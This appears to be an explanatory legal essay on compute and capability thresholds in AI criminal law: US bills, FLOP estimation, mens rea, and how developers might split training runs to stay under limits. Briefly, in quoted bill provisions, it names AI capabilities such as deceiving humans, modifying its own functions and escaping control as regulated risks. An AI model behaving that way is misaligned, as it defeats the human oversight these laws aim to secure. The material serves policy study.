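# Compute and capability thresholds as criminal triggers: evasion, structuring and obsolescence

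## How a compute or capability figure becomes part of a crime

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence usually apply only to the largest models, which most legislators define by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California and New York have set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union at 10^25. Developers above the threshold have transparency and risk management duties and face fines if they neglect them. Since 2024, members of the US Congress have proposed bills with prison sentences of ten or twenty years for conduct that is criminal only above such a threshold, or only once a model has a stated capability.

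A crime defined partly by a compute or capability figure is a threshold offence, and the figure matters more there than in a reporting rule. A prosecutor may have to prove the figure to a jury, and conviction may require that the accused knew it. A developer facing prison also has a strong reason to stay just below the threshold. How much each of these matters depends largely on where the drafters put the figure in the statute.

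### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers find good values for the weights by training. A computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and starts again with the next batch. All of this is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of such operations over the whole process, and its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers held by a computer. (Engineers use a near-identical abbreviation for a speed, operations per second. The thresholds for models are counts.)

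Two bills from 2024, one in the US Senate and one in California, use the figure of 10^26 operations and also define a very large computing facility as one with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Such a facility would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at its peak rate. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so the work would take some weeks. A single chip capable of 10^15 operations per second would need about three thousand years.

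Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. They use the number of operations in training as a proxy because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, comes close to describing compute this way. It directs an official to set the compute figure so that it covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others.

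Training compute has real advantages as a proxy. Developers can measure it, since they know what hardware they ran and for how long. They also know before a large run begins whether it will pass the threshold, because they have to reserve chips and electricity in advance. A statute can therefore apply from the start of training, whereas a capability can be detected only once a model exists and somebody tests it. Finally, few firms can afford to exceed the threshold. The California bill of 2024 paired 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million, a sum that excludes nearly every university and start-up.

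Two models that used the same amount of training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. A threshold that tracks danger poorly may only create some paperwork for a harmless developer in a civil regime, but in a criminal statute it could send someone to prison over a harmless model while a more dangerous one, trained more cleverly with less compute, stays lawful. However, a numerical threshold gives fairer notice. People should be able to tell in advance what criminal law forbids, and a number makes that easier than a phrase such as "exceeds human cognitive performance".

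### What a prosecutor has to prove

In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. One element is conduct, such as training a model, releasing it or signing a certificate. The conduct is usually criminal only in certain circumstances, and a compute or capability threshold is normally one of these. For example, a law might make it a crime to train a model with more than a stated number of operations, though training a model is otherwise lawful. Some crimes also require a result, such as a death. Most of the bills discussed here do not, because their sponsors want to act before any harm occurs.

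The mental element, or *mens rea*, is what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded. Three grades of it recur in the AI bills. A person acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make the conduct an offence. In most US regulatory crimes, a person acts wilfully if they also know that the conduct is unlawful. The Supreme Court read the term that way in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about dealing in firearms without a licence. Recklessness is a lower standard than either, and requires only that the accused consciously ran a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

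It is hard to decide how the mental element of a threshold offence should apply to the figure. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that a rifle's owner knew it had the features that made it a machinegun in law. A court applying the same reasoning to compute would ask whether the developer knew that the count had passed 10^26 operations, not just that the run was large. Under a recklessness standard, a developer with a doubtful estimate could be guilty without knowing the true count.

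### A figure in the prohibited act

The simplest design bans training a model with more than a set number of operations, or building a model with a specified capability. Anyone who does so with the required mental element commits the crime, and no official has to act first.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest bill in Congress to this. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September. The Senate bill is S. 5493. The Act sets a capability threshold for a permanent ban and a compute threshold for a temporary pause.

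The ban covers artificial superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one with sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' definition was wider a few weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their forthcoming bill, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that only equals people at most tasks would meet the earlier definition but, on Cappelletti's account, not the later one, and twenty years in prison could depend on the difference.

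A second prohibition covers less advanced systems. The text, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), treats a trait as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six such traits. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment inside the developer's own company counts. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The words "possess" and "fund" extend liability beyond developers to investors and anyone who holds a copy of the weights. The sponsors have described current models as able to automate research, so by their account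 the prohibition would cover existing systems as soon as it took effect.

The compute figure determines which systems the pause covers. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the section-by-section summary defines advanced AI systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. Work on them would stop immediately and could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call adds that they would have to file plans before development and obtain final approval before public release.

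Sanders and Casar say that any person who "attempts to violate or circumvent the pauses and prohibitions" would face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face what they call the corporate death penalty. They compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If their summary is accurate, the prison term would apply to violations of the pause as well as the ban, so training a model with 10^25 operations during the pause would be a crime regardless of the model's capabilities. Cappelletti, however, writes of up to 20 years "in some cases", which leaves room for a lower maximum where someone breaks only the pause.

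The mental element makes this stricter still. Reason reports that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and its engineers warn that the estimate could be a quarter too low. If they are right, the run will end at about 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. A company that went ahead anyway would struggle to deny that it had consciously taken the risk. Under a wilfulness standard, the same company would probably escape conviction because it had tried, though carelessly, to comply.

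"Circumvent" is harder to interpret, and the sponsors' summary doesn't define it. Read narrowly, it covers disguise, such as false records or a sham division of one project between two companies. Read broadly, it also covers a developer that designs a run to end at 9.9 × 10^24 because the pause begins at 10^25, so a run below the threshold could still be criminal. But people who obey a limit also stay below it on purpose, so a workable offence has to distinguish evasion from compliance more clearly than the word "circumvent" does.

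### A figure in a duty

A legislature can instead allow training above the figure, impose duties on those who do it, and make some breaches of those duties a crime. California came close to this in 2024. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, applied to "covered models". A model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them.

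The developer of a covered model had to put safeguards in place before training, including the ability to shut the model down promptly. Every year it had to certify its compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification. A developer could claim an exemption for a model without hazardous capabilities, but it had to certify the basis for that view, also under penalty of perjury. Breaches of the safety duties carried only civil penalties. According to the Legislature's digest, the bill expanded the scope of the crime of perjury.

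Here the compute figure determined who had to sign, but the crime was lying in the signed statement, which greatly narrows criminal exposure. Perjury requires a statement that the signatory knows to be false, so an honest miscount would not have qualified. A developer that wrongly concluded that its model was too small, and therefore filed nothing, would have broken a civil duty but would not have committed perjury, because it had sworn to nothing. The bill also protected good-faith mistakes about the exemption, provided that the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the perjury provisions with civil penalties in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

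The federal government backed a compute-based reporting duty with a criminal penalty for about fifteen months. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which makes wilful failure to supply required information a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A general federal statute still punishes knowingly and wilfully false statements to the government with up to five years in prison, so a developer that lied to a federal agency about its compute would risk prosecution even if the reporting law itself had only civil penalties.

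### A figure in the power to give orders

In the remaining design, crossing the threshold is lawful and may lead only to paperwork. But it also allows an official to issue an order to the developer, and disobeying that order is a crime.

An early example is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S. 5616, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced that December. The bill covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, was either general-purpose or designed for outputs in fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations, and was available to users in the United States. Under the bill, anyone who wanted to release such a model had to run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. An Under Secretary of Commerce could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit release if the model posed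 insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security.

Under Section 9, a person who knowingly released a model after such a prohibition would have faced up to ten years in prison. A person who skipped the evaluation would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day but no prison term. Oddly, this made a developer that skipped the evaluation safer from prosecution than one that sought it and then ignored a prohibition. The definition was also flawed, because users generally cannot reach a model before release. A developer could therefore argue that a model awaiting review did not yet meet the definition, so the Under Secretary had no power to prohibit it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

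The 22 July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act is the most developed version of this design. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that was trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A "frontier developer" is an entity that has trained such a model or has begun to. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years have heavier duties of reporting, audit and outside verification. Breach of those duties is a civil matter, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office.

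Section 8 introduces prison penalties and applies to every frontier developer regardless of revenue. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. This is a capability test of a sort, but an official must apply it to a particular model before anyone can commit a crime.

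The Secretary begins by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before doing so, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary bears the burden of showing adequate evidence, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

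An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of it and acts in concert with them. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it also covers certain models derived from the one it names. A person who breaks the order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day a separate violation. A person who wilfully breaks it, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a breach, commits a crime and faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both. Because the maximum criminal fine is a tenth of the civil one, the criminal clause adds little to a company's financial risk. It mainly affects individuals, who can be imprisoned, including executives who give instructions and contractors who have never trained a model themselves.

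At such a trial the prosecution would concentrate on proving that the order existed, that the accused knew of it, and that the accused knowingly defied it. The 10^26 figure would matter less, but it would still matter because the Secretary has power only over a frontier model. A defendant might argue that the true count was 9 × 10^25 and the order was therefore void. But Section 8 bars anyone from reopening the validity of a final order in "an action under subsection (m)", the subsection that contains both the civil and the criminal penalties. "Action" may mean only a civil suit. If it includes a prosecution, a developer would have to dispute the count in the Washington court and could not wait to raise the argument before a jury.

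The Supreme Court has accepted such arrangements before, within limits. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), it let Congress bar people charged with breaking wartime price controls from attacking the regulations at trial, because they had had another way to challenge them. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), it read a similar bar in the Clean Air Act narrowly and allowed a defendant to argue that the rule was not an "emission standard". A developer below the figure could argue similarly that an order about a smaller model is not an emergency order under the Act, and that argument seems respectable. Provisional orders are more troubling, because wilfully breaking one is also a crime, yet until a final order follows, courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

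Defendants could exploit flaws in the drafting. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a qualifying run, but a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" above the figure, and a foundation model must already be available or in use in commerce. If the Secretary halts a company's first large run halfway, it is unclear whether a frontier model exists yet. The definition of a frontier developer, on which a ten-year sentence depends, also carelessly cites "subsection (l)" for the compute figure, although the definitions are numbered, not lettered. A judge would surely correct this, since l is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is the right one.

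An order-based offence gives the accused much better warning than a flat ban does. Nobody goes to prison for a miscount or has to guess whether a model is dangerous enough. But the crime depends on an official noticing the danger in time and being willing to act. A model just below the figure also falls outside section 8, however dangerous it is, unless it derives from a model that an order already covers.

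### Civil regimes and the present state of the law

The laws that now set compute thresholds rely on monetary penalties. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, uses the same 10^26 figure and has civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Rep. Trahan's office lists these two laws and an Illinois statute, SB 315, as the kind of state law that the FRONTIER Act would displace. The Act covers state duties on risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, but its wording seems to leave room for a state to ban training outright above a set amount of compute.

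The EU's AI Act uses its compute figure as evidence rather than as a definition. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties, but its provider may try to rebut the presumption. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A criminal statute could borrow this approach only with care, because shifting the burden of proof to the accused on an element of the crime raises constitutional problems in the United States.

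A pending federal bill shows that a licensing rule need not involve prison either. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Secretary of Energy could replace that definition by a rule that Congress approves. Developers could not release a covered system without complying, and the text on congress.wiki sets the penalty at no less than $1 million a day. S. 5616 likewise set only a daily fine, of up to $1 million, for releasing a model without the required evaluation, and reserved prison for people who knowingly released one after an official had prohibited it.

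| Law or bill | Threshold | Conduct | Sanction | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Wilful breach of an emergency order | Up to 10 years; fine up to $1 million per violation | House bill, July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Listed capabilities; 10^25 FLOP or more for the pause | Building or deploying banned systems; breaking or circumventing the pause | Up to 20 years; "corporate death penalty" | Senate bill, September 2026 |
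| S. 5616 | More than 10^26 FLOP, plus type of model and US access | Knowing release after a prohibition | Up to 10 years | Lapsed January 2025 |
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | False certificate; breach of safety duties | Perjury; civil penalties | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 FLOP | Release without compliance | At least $1 million a day | Senate bill, September 2025 |
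| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Breach of transparency and reporting duties | Civil, up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Breach of safety and reporting duties | Civil, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Breach of duties for high-impact models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force; fines since August 2026 |

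None of the enacted laws in the table makes it a crime to cross a training-compute figure. Apart from the Defense Production Act reports, the US rule that came closest was a January 2025 export regulation, which would have required licences to export the weights of certain models trained above 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Export control also has a history of limits backed by criminal penalties, but these were written for chips.

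Any federal bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. From the start, Cappelletti thought the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass. Reason reports that Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would rely on a capability threshold and might contain no compute figure.

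## Counting training compute, and splitting a run to stay below the limit

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run rather than counting them directly. They base the estimate either on the size of the model and its training data or on the chips they used, and the two methods can put the same model on opposite sides of a legal threshold. Statutes also differ on which operations count toward the total, and some leave the question open. An honest developer near the threshold may therefore not know whether it has crossed it. Developers may also try to evade the threshold by splitting a large run into several smaller ones that each look lawful.

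### Two ways to estimate the total

The usual estimate for a language model is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the developer trains the model. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find how to adjust each weight takes about four.

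Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 28% below the 10^26 threshold. Suppose the developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The total rises to 1.02 × 10^26, 2% above the threshold.

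*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, and a fuller calculation that allowed for long passages of text gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. That hardly matters for most purposes, but it would decide a case in which the limit was 10^26 and the simple formula gave 9.6 × 10^25. The formula also needs the right parameter count, P. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and P should include only those. An investigator who knew just the advertised size of such a model could overestimate its compute several times over.

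The other method calculates compute from hardware use: C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the run achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both formulas and use a peak of 989 × 10^12 operations per second for the H100, a common Nvidia chip.

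Suppose a cloud company's invoices show that a developer used 71 million H100-hours, for example 30,000 chips for about 99 days. At peak speed these chips would have performed 2.53 × 10^26 operations. But chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and the invoices do not show how much. At 35% utilisation the total is 8.8 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% it is 1.26 × 10^26. The run passed 10^26 operations only if utilisation averaged more than about 39.6%.

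If every value between 35% and 50% were equally likely, the chance that the run had crossed would be about 70%. This would be enough in a civil case, where the claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, but it is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. The true uncertainty may be greater. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, which would put the total anywhere from 5.1 × 10^25 to 1.52 × 10^26. The chip's peak speed also roughly doubles when it uses less precise 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so someone who did not know which format the developer used could be wrong by another factor of two.

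The developer's logs would settle most of this. US prosecutors can subpoena them, because a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination. But the logs may be abroad, or the developer may not have kept them. Without them, a prosecutor might fail to prove that a run exceeded the limit by 20%, let alone 2%.

Good records do not remove all the uncertainty. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. That margin is sensible for deciding who should notify a regulator, but under a criminal statute with a threshold of 10^26, the true total could be on either side of the threshold if the estimate were between about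 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26.

### Which operations belong in the total

California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same words as SB 53. (The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives misprints the figure as "10✖26", literally 260 operations, which a court would surely correct.) Under both texts, the 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning count, so the model in the example is over the threshold.

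An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, treated fine-tuning separately. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model would itself have been covered only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That rule would have protected small firms that adapted a large model cheaply.

Reinforcement learning is harder to count than ordinary training because much of the compute goes into generating attempts rather than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for each move in its practice games took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11. Leaving out the search would miss more than 99% of the compute. Neither US text expressly covers the attempts,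 although "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes them.

Synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one, raises a similar problem. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it if the data is not publicly accessible, including compute for samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose a tenth of the 30 trillion tokens in the example came from the developer's own 400-billion-parameter model, and the developer kept one sample in ten. It would have generated 30 trillion tokens to keep 3 trillion, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations at two operations per parameter per token. If this developer used only 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, its total would be 8.2 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and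 1.06 × 10^26 with it.

Erben and colleagues recommended not counting the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, since such data resembles any other dataset, but acknowledged that a recital of the AI Act supports counting it. The US texts do not mention synthetic data. A prosecutor could argue that a model "was trained using" all the compute that went into its training material. The defence would reply that the statute lists training and modification, not the preparation of data. American courts resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused, so the defence would probably win.

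| Compute spent on | FRONTIER Act and SB 53 | European Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples | Excluded if reusable |
| Public synthetic data | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded if reusable |
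| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Excluded if only people learnt from them | Excluded |
| Testing the model | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded |
| Merging separately trained models | Not mentioned | Adds the compute of each | Adds the compute of each, counting any shared base once |

(The Commission also excludes the compute that went into training a teacher model used for distillation.)

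Failed runs matter most when the evidence comes from hardware, because invoices and power bills cover everything the chips did. Suppose investigators use such records to calculate a total of 1.02 × 10^26, and the developer shows that a fault forced it to discard and repeat 2% of the work. If discarded work does not count, the total falls just below the limit of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave small techniques out of their detailed reports if together they used less than 20% of the compute. That rule is practical for reporting, but 20% is ten times the margin by which the model in this example exceeds the limit.

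### When the offence is complete, and what the accused must know

On 30,000 H100s running at a steady rate, the run in the example would pass 10^25 operations on its tenth day and 10^26 on its 97th. If a statute simply banned training above 10^26, the developer would not complete the offence until day 97. It could stop on day 96 and lawfully keep a model almost as capable as the forbidden one. Prosecutors could step in earlier only if the statute also covered attempts, because there is no general federal crime of attempt. Sanders and Casar's summary includes attempts. An attempt requires intent and a substantial step, and reserving 71 million chip-hours for a run planned at 1.02 × 10^26 would probably qualify.

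The FRONTIER Act applies earlier because a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. The legal status of the developer in the example during the first 69 days would therefore depend on its plans. It arguably qualified on day one if it planned the reinforcement learning from the outset. If it meant to stop at 7.2 × 10^25 and added the reinforcement learning later, it qualified only when that stage began, around day 70.

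Training may also continue after release. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts, including work done once the model is on the market, as development of the same model. A model can therefore cross the threshold while customers are using it.

Under the reasoning in *Staples*, the accused must know that the total is above the limit, but need not know the exact number. Unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, *Staples* seems a better guide than the drug cases, in which federal appeals courts have generally held that a dealer can receive the higher sentence for a large quantity without knowing the quantity. Dealing in any amount is already a crime, so the weight affects only the punishment, whereas training becomes a crime only when it exceeds the compute limit. *Rehaif v. United States* (2019) also supports requiring knowledge.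 In that case, the Supreme Court required proof that a man charged with unlawfully possessing a gun knew he belonged to a group forbidden to have one.

Prosecutors may find it easier to prove that a developer knew a run would cross the limit than to prove how much compute the run used. According to Erben and colleagues, developers have only rough estimates months ahead, but can predict the compute with high confidence in the last two weeks before training, when they commit the chips. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before the main run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission can now impose fines (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so providers have a strong reason to put their estimates in writing. A spreadsheet that projected 1.02 × 10^26 would be good evidence of what its author expected, but not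 of how much compute the run used.

A developer could avoid adding up the figures and then claim not to have known that a run crossed the threshold, but the doctrine of wilful blindness limits this defence. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who told staff to stop recording chip-hours as a run neared the threshold would fit that description, but one who never asked about the total might not. In a large company, one team may know the number of tokens and another the number of chip-hours, and American courts disagree about whether a prosecutor can combine what different employees knew.

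### Verifying declared and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish two problems for the authorities. A developer may declare a run but understate its compute, or may not declare the run at all. Their advice does not represent the Commission's position.

For a declared run, they would have regulators compare the estimate based on parameters and tokens with the one based on hardware, and perhaps with a third based on electricity use. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. This test might catch a developer that reported a tenth of its true compute, but it could not distinguish 9 × 10^25 operations from 1.02 × 10^26. The developer also supplies the inputs to each calculation, so a consistent set of false figures would pass.

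Cloud companies offer a more independent check. They already know how many chips a customer rented, for how long and with what network connections, because they need this for billing and maintenance. A regulator could use these data to calculate the largest training run the customer could have done on those chips. But some developers belong to the same corporate group as their cloud provider, and about three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need help from other governments.

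Finding undeclared runs requires finding whoever has enough chips to carry them out. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that regulators keep a map of large computing clusters, using public announcements, compulsory reports, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy data. They also suggest estimating the compute a model probably needed from its test results, and protecting employees who report violations. The test results would be weak evidence in court, since a model may do unusually well because its developer found a better training method. An engineer who worked on the run could give much more useful evidence by explaining what it was for, who approved it and where the logs are. This would help prove both how much compute was used and that the developer knew the amount.

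Erben and colleagues add that a sufficiently motivated developer might escape these checks by splitting its work among cloud companies. Each company would then hold accurate records of a run that seemed too small to matter.

### Four runs of 3 × 10^25

Compute structuring means splitting or altering computing work to avoid a legal threshold. The name comes from the financial offence of breaking up transactions to avoid a reporting limit. Suppose a model needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations and someone divides the work into four runs of 3 × 10^25. The runs might follow one another, each starting from the partly trained model the last one produced. They might happen at the same time with different cloud providers and exchange results as they go. Or four separate firms might each carry out one. Whether any of these arrangements avoids the threshold depends on whether the law requires the operations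 from all four runs to be added together.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model in two sentences. The first requires that the model "was trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. The second lists what this quantity "includes", ending with any "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

If one company carries out four successive runs, the total should be 1.2 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold a third of the way through the last run. The second sentence is plainly meant to add later work to earlier work, but its drafting gives the defence two arguments. A partly trained model that never left the company may not count as a foundation model, since the Act requires one to be available or in use in commerce. The Act also defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed,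 such as releasing its weights, and continued training of a model still below the threshold does not fit that definition. A court would probably avoid both problems by treating the four runs as one original run with pauses, or by relying on the word "includes", which does not normally introduce a complete list. Congress could remove the doubt by referring to all training that contributed to the final weights.

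If one company splits training into four linked runs in four companies' data centres, it still trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because the definition doesn't depend on where the chips are or who owns them. The Act is less clear about a company that trains four models independently and merges them at the end, because it refers to "the original training run" in the singular. The European Commission expressly adds the compute of all the merged models. Erben and colleagues agree for most mergers, but for models built by combining others as components, they would count only the largest component. The total would then be 3 × 10^25 instead of 1.2 × 10^26. They concede that developers might exploit this rule and that regulators might then have to add up all the components.

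The total is hardest to determine when separate firms train the same model. Suppose four firms train a model in turn, each using 3 × 10^25 operations. The Act counts modifications that "the developer" applies. If "the developer" means only the last firm, the total is 6 × 10^25, the original run plus that firm's own work. If the original run also counts only when the same firm carried it out, the total is 3 × 10^25. The total reaches 1.2 × 10^26 only if "the developer" means all four firms, or if the general words of the first sentence cover every firm's work regardless of the second sentence.

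Even that might not be enough to regulate anyone. The finished model might be a frontier model, but a frontier developer must itself have trained, or begun to train, a model with compute above the threshold, and none of the four firms used more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

The Act does not clearly combine the compute of companies under common ownership. It adds the revenue and AI spending of a frontier developer and its affiliates "collectively" to determine whether the developer is large, but its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer contain no such language. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court presumed that when Congress includes language in one part of a statute and omits it from another, it does so on purpose. On that basis, four subsidiaries of one parent would count their compute separately. The definition of an affiliate also covers control "through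 an intermediary" but does not mention direct control, so a subsidiary that the parent owns directly may fall outside it. An emergency order binds affiliates, but the Secretary can issue one only if a frontier model exists.

Prosecutors could also argue that if the subsidiaries acted on the parent's instructions, a court should treat their work as the parent's own. Under a flat ban, federal conspiracy law would cover an agreement to train a forbidden model together, and another federal statute punishes anyone who wilfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime if they did it themselves. These arguments depend on proving coordination, so they would not and should not apply to four independent firms that each improved an openly available model for its own reasons.

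A legislature cannot simply add up all the compute behind every model, because that could catch innocent developers. Suppose a large company publishes a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and a start-up fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26. If the original run counts regardless of who carried it out, the start-up becomes a frontier developer even though it contributed only about 2% of the compute.

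The Commission protects such firms with a separate test. As a guide, it regards a firm that modifies another's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm can stay just within this limit too. Of the four firms, the second doubles the compute behind the model it received and the third adds half, but the last adds 3 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25, which is exactly a third and so does not exceed the limit. The Commission can depart from its guide in a civil case, because the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. A criminal court would need the statute itself to identify who is responsible. A separate offence of splitting work to avoid the threshold could do so on the basis of purpose, but without one the prosecution has to rely on the definition of a provider.

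### Detecting a split run

An aggregation rule is of little use if nobody can tell which runs belong together. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), presented at AAAI, a leading AI conference, proposes a way for cloud companies and a regulator to identify related runs.

Their proposal rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to host the training of a frontier model.
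- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
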